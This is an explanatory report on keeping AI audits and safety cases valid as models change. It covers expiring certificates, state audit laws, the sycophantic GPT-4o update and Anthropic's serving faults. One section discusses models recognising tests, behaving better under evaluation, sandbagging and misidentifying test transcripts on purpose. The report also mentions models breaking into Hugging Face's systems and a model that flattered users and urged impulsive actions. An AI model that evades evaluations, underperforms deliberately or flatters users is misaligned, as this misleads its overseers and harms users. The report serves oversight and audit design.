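| The safety team can stop a release and doesn't report to the head of product | Interviews and records every six months | B |
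| No serious incident casts doubt on the findings | Review after each incident | A and B |

Both findings end on 1 March 2028 even if every condition still holds.

On 10 May 2027 the developer loosens the filter because customers have complained that it refuses harmless requests. In the next weekly test the filter blocks 93% of the dangerous requests, down from 97%. The auditor suspends finding A and tells everyone who relies on the certificate. A week later, after the developer has restored the old setting, the filter passes again and the auditor reinstates finding A. Finding B stands unless the developer skipped a step of its procedure when it changed the filter.

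In July the developer fine-tunes the model and gives the auditor four weeks' notice that it will release the result as model 3.3. The auditor repeats the hacking tests, reuses its evidence about the filter where that still applies, and has a finding ready on the day of release. Customers who stay on model 3.2 keep the original finding. If the developer had released model 3.3 without warning, finding A would not have covered it. The daily comparison would have revealed the change within a day, but customers would already have been using the new version. Like a classification society, the auditor can withdraw its finding but can't stop the release.

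On 1 October the developer reorganises, and the safety team now reports to the head of product. No software monitors such changes. The last governance review was on 1 September, and the next is due on 1 March 2028, the day finding B expires. Unless somebody tells the auditor sooner, the auditor will discover the change only at that review, and the finding will look valid for five months after its basis has gone.

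This certificate also has a gap. If the developer let model 3.2 use ten times as much computation for each answer, the model might become much better at hacking, and none of the five conditions would fail. A weekly run of hacking tasks would be a sensible sixth condition, because it would catch an increase in hacking ability whatever the cause.

### What developers and auditors have tried since

In August 2026 Google DeepMind, AVERI and several partners announced the first "double-blind" evaluation of a leading company's proprietary model. Until then, either the evaluator had to send its questions to the developer, which might train on them, or the developer had to hand over the model's weights.

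The pilot used a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose hardware can prove which program it is running. After both sides approved the code, Google's encrypted weights and AVERI's encrypted questions went into the enclave, where the model answered the questions. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the results of its run, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. The Singapore AI Safety Institute carried out a separate evaluation with its own questions.

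*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this as a way to stop developers from seeing test questions in advance. It does that well, and improves on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, which used GPT-2, an old public model. But the pilot was much narrower than an AAL-2 audit. The evaluators tested the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and not the company's decisions. The method could also help with expiring findings. If the computers that serve customers could give the same kind of proof, an auditor could check the first condition of the sample certificate without trusting the developer's records.

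METR's investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems was closer to an event-driven review. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

More audits should follow soon. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord that calls for independent audits, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audit. A company could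 therefore keep its pledge by signing a contract in December, even if the audit produced no findings until much later.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule allowing only accredited firms to do this work, but the question is still a good one. Brundage and colleagues want a body that can inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation, like the one the United States set up for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

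### Private verifiers that a government licenses

With SB 813, California has begun to decide who may call themselves a qualified verifier. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

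The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lists what the agency must consider before suspending a verifier, including conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and material misstatements in audit reports. It has no equivalent for the AI systems themselves, sets no interval for repeating an assessment, and doesn't require an assessment to lapse when a model changes. A designated verifier could make its findings expire as part of its own method, but it could also issue a report with no end date.

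California's arrangement under SB 813 resembles a flag administration choosing its recognised organisations, but the bill doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier.

California's law also gives developers little reason to volunteer for audits. The law firm Pillsbury noted in 2025 that certification might have served as a defence in court under an earlier version of the bill. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but doesn't settle it. That seems right for the people harmed, since a model may have changed several times between the audit and the accident. But shipowners buy classification because they can hardly trade without it, and California has not yet put comparable pressure on developers.

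A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, so its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

Illinois went further and made audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's compliance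 with the Act. A classification society writes the rules it applies, but the Act has developers write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor might confirm that a company had faithfully followed a weak one.

With only one audit a year, a developer could also launch and replace a model between audits, although the auditor could still examine the records afterwards.

At the federal level, a draft Great American AI Act would have the director of the government's AI standards centre license the verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large developers would need an audit twice a year, and the verifiers would get some protection from lawsuits, IAPP's *A view from DC* reported in June. That protection might attract more firms to a small profession, but it would also weaken one of the few penalties for a careless audit. Weak penalties were a problem with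 classification societies too.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three proposals for what should happen when a verifier finds an unacceptable risk. The federal draft would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene, Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a release, and OpenAI's would give the government an advisory role. Fathom, a non-profit that backed SB 813, prefers verifiers that test models over ones that only check paperwork. If the government could only give advice, a verifier's adverse finding would have much less effect than a ship's loss of class.

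### Certification linked to insurance

In 2025, a start-up called the AI Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a voluntary commercial standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. The standard links certification to insurance against losses the agents cause. A certificate lasts a year, and the agent must go through technical tests at least every three months during that time.

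Testing quarterly instead of annually cuts the average wait before a test can catch a fault from six months to six weeks. But an agent updated monthly would still go through two or three versions between tests, so quarterly tests work better against drift than against deliberate changes.

AIUC-1 resembles the original Lloyd's register, which also served insurers. An insurer that pays for accidents loses money if its tests are too lenient, so it has more reason to test strictly than an auditor who only collects a fee, at least for losses that the policy covers. An insurer whose policy has a $50 million limit has no more reason to worry about a $10 billion catastrophe than about a $50 million one.

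The company is also involved in the wider campaign for audits. Two of its staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and it helps fund AVERI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

| Design | Status in December 2026 | When someone must look again | Nearest equivalent in shipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiring findings, from Brundage and colleagues | Proposal, with pilots of some parts | At set intervals, after major events, and when a condition fails | Class, with periodic and event-driven surveys |
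| California's SB 813 | Law from 1 January 2027; criteria due by 2028; voluntary for developers | No rule | A flag administration recognising a society |
| Illinois's audit law | Audits compulsory from 1 January 2028 | Every year | Annual survey, but without a class to lose |
| AIUC-1 | On sale; voluntary | Tests at least every three months; new certificate every year | The insurers' register at Lloyd's |

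### Deciding which changes end a finding

Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreement on how much an AI system must change before it needs a new audit. Financial auditors have established thresholds for what counts as material, but AI auditors have no accepted figure for, say, how much better at hacking a model may become before it must be audited again.

A strict threshold would be expensive. The developer in the previous section made 16 smaller changes a year. If each led to a new AAL-1 audit, the audits would cost between $4.8 million and $9.6 million a year, at least as much as the several million dollars estimated for continuous oversight at AAL-3. If each audit took three weeks, they would also take up 48 weeks of the year.

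Strict conditions produce false alarms too. In the sample certificate, a filter that truly blocks 96% of dangerous requests would score below 95% by chance in about one week in 20. Over a year, the auditor would be more than 90% likely to suspend the finding at least once without good reason. After several false alarms, customers would probably start to ignore suspensions. The auditor could repeat a failed test before acting, but this would delay the response to a real fault by a few days.

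Without an industry-wide threshold, each certificate could state its own, as the sample certificate does. Customers could read the conditions and decide whether they are strict enough, but few would compare the details, and developers would have a reason to choose auditors who write loose conditions.

Classification societies have no single number for this either, but each applies the same rules to every owner instead of negotiating them ship by ship. An accreditation body for AI auditors could similarly set minimum conditions for every certificate, covering the weights, tools, filters and reasoning budget. It would have to revise them often because, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

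The lack of a threshold for material change is a good reason to start with simple facts that software can check. It's a weaker argument against expiring findings in general, because issuing a finding that never expires also means judging that no change will ever matter.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

AI auditing is heading towards the arrangement that drew criticism after the Erika and Prestige sank, in which the owner pays the inspector. SB 813 allows a verifier to accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

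That condition addresses only the crudest form of bias. An auditor may still hope to be hired again next year, or need cooperation to see the developer's next model. Even a non-profit can find such dependence hard to avoid, because a thorough investigation takes a great deal of computing and the developer is the obvious supplier. METR, for example, received free credits from OpenAI, though this doesn't show that it softened its conclusions.

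Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards such as public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit. They also want audit firms to avoid depending too much on one client. Other professions often cap a single client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, for equal fees, would get almost 17% from each, so it would need other clients or a higher cap.

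Someone else could pay, such as insurers or business customers, or the money could come from a fund that a regulator manages or a levy on the industry. A 0.1% levy on a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million, enough for up to 20 audits at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues require outside payment at AAL-3 but don't choose among these options, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

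Changing who chooses the auditor may matter more than changing who pays. If a levy funded the audit but the developer still picked the auditor, a strict firm could lose its client to a lenient one. A regulator that assigned auditors from an approved list would remove that pressure to be lenient, even if the developer continued to pay. The developer could object that some auditors on the list lack the skill to test its models, a fair concern while there are so few qualified auditors.

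### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a ship's hull, an AI model might behave better during an inspection if something in its input suggests a test, such as an oddly neat scenario or a question that resembles a published benchmark. The audit would then overstate how well the model behaves in ordinary use.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave leading models transcripts from both tests and real use. The best models told the two apart much more reliably than chance, though not as well as people did. Models have become far more capable since then, so today's are probably better at it. A model that recognises a test could act differently during it, though it won't necessarily do so.

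The effect on an audit could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases of a certain kind, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of the auditor's tests. The auditor will measure 0.4%, one-fifth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in that figure without making it more accurate.

Double-blind evaluation doesn't solve this problem. It hides the questions from the developer, but the model still has to read them.

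Other methods help more. Auditors can build tests from records of real use, with private details removed, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. At AAL-2 they can also look inside the model for signs of "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly to appear less capable. Monitoring live behaviour avoids much of this difficulty because the cases are real. But real users seldom attempt the worst things that auditors want to know about, so monitoring may reveal a danger only after someone has succeeded. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to, even without the problem of models recognising tests.

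Retraining makes the problem worse, especially for findings that expire. If a new version of the model recognised 95% of the tests instead of 80%, the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall from 0.4% to 0.1%. The new version would look four times as safe while behaving the same as before with real users. It would still meet a condition that sets a maximum rate of misbehaviour, so the monitoring software would raise no alarm.

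An auditor could give each new version a mixture of test and real transcripts, ask it to identify which are tests, and treat the old finding as expired if the new version does this much better than the audited one did. However, a model inclined to hide its behaviour during tests might also misidentify the transcripts on purpose.

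## Safety cases revised after each change, and two failures of deployed models in 2025

When a condition attached to an audit finding fails, the auditor knows that the finding has lapsed but may not know which tests to repeat. A safety case helps because, like the assurance cases in DNV's method, it records why each piece of evidence supports the conclusion. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), the conclusion is that an AI system used in a specific setting is unlikely to cause catastrophic outcomes. The same structure works for smaller harms, where it is easier to follow.

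### A safety case for a pharmacy chatbot

Imagine a pharmacy chain with a chatbot that answers adults' questions about medicines. The main claim is that at most 1 in 1,000 of its answers gives a customer a dangerous dose. Two narrower claims support it:

- The model writes a dangerous dose in at most 0.1% of answers. As evidence, pharmacists checked its answers to 3,000 test questions and found no dangerous doses.
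- A filter compares each dose with a database of maximum doses and blocks any that is too high. As evidence, engineers sent it 500 dangerous doses and it blocked them all.

The argument connects the evidence to the main claim. A dangerous answer reaches a customer only if the model makes a mistake and the filter then misses it. The tests show, at 95% confidence, that the model's error rate is below 0.1% and the filter's miss rate is below 0.6%. Multiplying the two gives about 6 in a million.

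But multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the filter catches the model's real mistakes as reliably as it caught the engineers' examples. A misspelt drug name might confuse both the model and the filter. When nobody has shown that two controls fail independently, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, more cautiously assumes that the chance of both failing could be as high as the smaller of their failure rates, which here is 0.1%. The main claim still holds, but the pharmacy can't show that the filter adds any safety margin.

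When the argument is written down, an outsider can challenge its assumption about independence, perhaps by trying a few hundred misspelt names. A list of test results would include the same figures but not that assumption.

### Revising the case when an indicator moves

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended safety cases for frontier models partly because safety cases are flexible. It listed when and how to update them after deployment as a question for research. Other industries had already worked on this question. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Denney and colleagues were the first to present "dynamic safety cases", which people revise throughout a system's life.

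Cârlan and co-authors (2024) proposed a dynamic version for frontier AI. It ties measurable indicators to individual claims, checks the case for consistency, and calls for a revision when an indicator moves. For the pharmacy chatbot, the indicators might look like this:

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | What prompts a revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model writes a dangerous dose in at most 0.1% of answers | Pharmacists review 250 real answers a week | The 95% upper bound rises above 0.1% |
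| The filter blocks dangerous doses | Engineers send 100 dangerous doses a week through the live filter | Any of them gets through |
| Customers are adults asking for themselves | Share of questions that mention a child | The share passes 1% |

A consistency check compares parts of the safety case with one another and with the running system. Software could detect in seconds that the case cites tests of version 1.0 while the website runs version 1.1. If someone added children's medicines to the database while the argument still covered only adults, a person would probably have to notice the mismatch.

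In later work, Denney and colleagues use counts from a system in operation to update the estimated probability of failure, then recalculate the whole system's risk. Suppose the pharmacists review 1,000 real answers over four weeks and find two dangerous doses. With the 3,000 clean tests, that makes 2 failures in 4,000, or 0.05%. The observed rate is still under the limit, but the 95% upper bound has risen from 0.10% to about 0.16%, so the evidence no longer supports the first claim. The pharmacy could improve the model, take the chatbot offline, or show that the filter catches mistakes like these two and rely on it more heavily.

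Published safety cases don't always include validity conditions or triggers for reassessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model isn't capable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The reviewers recommend that every operational case state the conditions under which it holds, as the European code requires of model reports, and list the events, such as a model update, that should prompt a reassessment. They warn that otherwise even a well-built case "degrades silently".

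### Deciding which evidence a change affects

Like DNV's method, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) lets a team reuse any evidence that an update hasn't affected. If the pharmacy's supplier retrains the model, the pharmacists can reuse their marking scheme, and their test questions if these haven't leaked into the training data, but not their verdicts on the old model's answers.

Srivastava proposes an Evidence Validity Register to track whether evidence is still valid. For each piece of evidence, the register lists the date, the exact configuration tested (the model, prompts, tools, permissions and data), a review date and sometimes an expiry date. Each entry also states how strongly the evidence depends on each component. That dependence and the size of a change determine how much the change affects the evidence.

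| Dependence on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Retest" means the evidence can't support new decisions, and can support an existing approval only until a stated deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved again, which Srivastava does not treat as safe. An entry that lists no dependencies needs a retest after any change bigger than a patch, so nobody can protect old evidence by leaving that field blank.

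The pharmacists' 3,000 tests become invalid if the supplier calls its retraining a major change, but only need a review if it calls the same retraining a patch. A major change also requires a review of the filter tests, which depend on the model only peripherally. The result therefore still depends heavily on who decides how big a change is, as it does with software updates on ships. Srivastava describes the table as illustrative defaults and has not tested whether the register improves decisions.

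The age of evidence alone is a poor guide to whether it is still valid. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that a new model may do about as well as its predecessor on one task and far better on another. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, although the test conditions also differed. Findings about how people and institutions use AI may stay valid longer than findings about a particular model.

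### How much evidence carries over after an update

Suppose the supplier fine-tunes the model, and at most 2% of its answers change on the same mix of questions. The old evidence then loses most of its value for a claim about rare failures, even though at least 98% of the answers are unchanged.

Any dangerous answer from the new model is either one that the old model also gave or one that changed. The 3,000 clean tests limit the first group to about 0.1% of all questions. They put no limit on the second group, because nobody tested answers that the old model never gave. All of the changed answers could be dangerous, so the bound is:

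new failure rate ≤ 0.1% + 2% = 2.1%

That is 21 times the old bound. The true rate may be the same as before or lower, but the old tests can't show whether an update makes 2% of answers friendlier or makes them dangerous.

Whether this matters depends on how strict the claim is. After the update, the old tests would still support a claim that at most 5% of answers are wrong, but not a claim of at most 0.1%. A register that sorts changes only by size will therefore be too lenient about small updates when the claim is strict. Small updates also add up, and after five of this kind the old tests would support no bound tighter than 10.1%. Srivastava's register does not model this accumulation, and he suggests organisations set their own cumulative limit.

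About 3,000 new tests without a failure would restore the 0.1% bound. This is why a small update can need as much testing as a new model, and why changes preapproved by the FDA still have to pass tests each time.

If expert checking is the main cost, the side-by-side comparison suggested for the man-overboard detector is cheaper here too, because the pharmacists check only the answers that differ between the two versions. According to Srivastava's figures, 299 clean trials put a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If 299 changed answers contain no dangerous dose, the changed answers add at most 1% of 2%, or 0.02%, and the total bound is 0.12%. The pharmacists check 299 answers instead of 3,000, but the supplier has to run about 15,000 questions through both versions to find that many differences. (Two separate 95% bounds are only sure to hold together with 90% confidence, so a careful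 team would test somewhat more.)

The 2% figure needs evidence too. If the supplier compares 1,000 answers and 12 of them differ, it can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below 2%. For this claim, it should count an answer as different only if the advice changes, because many models choose their words partly at random and the same version may phrase an answer in two ways.

The calculation also assumes the same mix of questions as before. Someone who wants a dangerous answer will choose questions deliberately, and may look for the ones on which the new version behaves differently.

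### When another company runs the model

The pharmacy may not know that the model has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined model providers' documents and found that none obliges the provider to tell an auditor about a change. Providers announce some changes on their websites, but an auditor who looks only at the model's answers won't see the announcements.

The researchers also audited how models judge venture pitches. The models favored an elite education in all 16 runs, which spanned five providers and 13 months. But in one model, the detailed pattern of effects changed within a year, even though the model's name stayed the same. The general finding lasted longer than the details, which is a good reason to give them separate entries in a register.

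*Silent Updates* (2026) proposes criteria for scoring providers on this. One is whether an outsider can match the model that customers use to a specific published safety evaluation. Another is whether the provider repeats its evaluations systematically after updates, rather than occasionally.

Companies that build on these models are often unprepared. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes the legal department of a large aerospace company, where staff without engineering training had built an AI agent that began to handle sensitive work. Somebody asked how they would find out if it stopped working correctly, and nobody knew. Such an agent can get worse without anyone editing it if a supplier updates the model, a permission expires or its index of documents goes out of date.

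Levy and Berger recommend a map of everything the agent depends on and a list of minimum conditions for using it. Software checks the conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes. Their prototype gave the expected result in all six scenarios, but they wrote the scenarios themselves and have not measured how many real failures the prototype would miss.

### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

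OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though this is not a count of the people affected.

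The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal (a score that training pushes a model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. People also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked fine, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to confirm this. It released the model because of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

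By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A simple indicator could have caught this before release. OpenAI could have given both versions a set of prompts in which the user describes a bad plan or a false belief, and counted how often each version agreed. If agreement had doubled from 10% to 20%, about 200 prompts per version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its published description of how its models should behave discouraged sycophancy. A safety case built from that description would have contained a claim about sycophancy with no supporting evidence, and that gap would have been hard to overlook.

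A trigger alone, such as a rule that any new reward signal reopens every claim about behaviour, would have applied here but helped less. OpenAI did evaluate the new model, and without a test for sycophancy, a second evaluation would have looked just as good. Users' approval was a misleading indicator because flattery can raise it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it prominently. Under a register like Srivastava's, an engineer with the same expectation might well have classified the update as minor.

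### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), written for Anthropic, describes three overlapping faults in the computers and software that run the company's Claude models for customers.

| Fault | Began | Models | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fixed on 4 September; rollout finished by 18 September |
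| Misconfigured servers produced stray text, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 2 September |
| An error in a compiler sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. After engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread traffic across servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. On Amazon's platform the share peaked at 0.18%, so a finding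 about Sonnet 4 could have been correct for customers there but not for Anthropic's direct customers.

User complaints revealed the faults. Anthropic opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began, and its *Model output quality* (2025) says that detailed user reports helped to isolate the bugs. Complaints had jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

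Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025). Average scores also change little when a fault affects few requests. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of its tests but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. (McAllister gives no such figures.) If 0.8% of requests are affected, the average falls from 80% to 79.84%, and a tester would need about a million test requests before the fault and another million after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 16% are affected, the average falls to 76.8%, and about 2,600 requests in each period would be enough.

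The weights were not the cause, so a requirement that they stay identical would have been met throughout. A rule triggered by server changes would have applied on each important date, but engineers at a large AI company make such changes constantly. Repeating a full evaluation after every change would cost a lot and usually reveal no problems.

Indicators that measured the faults directly would have worked better. A counter for requests sent to the wrong kind of server would have shown the 0.8% on the first day. A script could have searched English answers for characters from other alphabets, and Anthropic has since added such a check. For the third fault, engineers could have run a sample of requests through both the fast approximate method for choosing words and the exact one, which Anthropic has since adopted. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance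 Issues* (2025), the software engineer Mike Hearn similarly criticizes the company for seeming to lack unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and for planning to rely even more on evaluations.

The compiler fault also shows the purpose of a dependency map. Engineers had added a workaround for a related bug in December 2024, and they removed it on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper error that it had been hiding. If they had recorded that the models' output quality depended on the workaround, its removal would have required a retest.

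Anthropic said that it would make its evaluations more sensitive and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Some of the same problems returned in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April to the product around the models:

- Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster.
- They introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions.
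- They added an instruction to keep answers short.

Users complained, but at first neither Anthropic's internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, four days after releasing it. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. This is the kind of trigger that the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend, applied to a component other than the model.

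### Blind spots and paperwork

All the indicators suggested above rely on hindsight. Monitors detect what they were built to measure, and a team that didn't think of sycophancy before April 2025 would not have put it in a safety case either. Adding an indicator after each incident protects better against a repeat of that incident than against a new kind of failure.

User reports partly make up for this, because users can complain about things that nobody listed. They mattered in all three episodes, and a safety case could treat a jump in complaints as an indicator, with a named person who has to explain it. This works for faults that users notice and dislike, but badly for flattery, which some users enjoy, and worse for dangerous abilities, since a person who finds that a model can help with an attack has no reason to report it. For those, developers still need people who search for new kinds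 of failure before release.

The other worry is that revising the safety case becomes a formality. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists practical obstacles to dynamic cases, including too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of updating an argument automatically, and a lack of common standards. A team that receives hundreds of alerts a week may start to approve revisions without reading them. Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy all of his rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

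Teams can reduce the work of revising a safety case by reviewing most evidence only when its review date arrives or something it depends on changes. Levy and Berger would reserve strict checks for agents that do important work. Srivastava also requires teams to set the pass mark before a test, so that they can't adjust it to fit the result. These measures don't help if the safety case's argument is wrong, so someone outside the team still has to read it and look for flaws.

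Using an AI system to do the reading would deal with the volume, but the system would need its own tests because, as Levy and Berger note, it can suffer from the same drift and broken connections as the agents it checks.

A more direct check is to cause a fault on purpose and see whether anyone notices, as Srivastava recommends for both safeguards and monitors. For example, Anthropic's engineers could send a small share of test traffic to the wrong servers and time how long the alarm takes. If a developer planted ten different faults in a year and its monitors caught six, it would know roughly how far to trust a month without alarms. The monitors would probably catch a smaller share of real faults, because those include faults nobody thought to plant.
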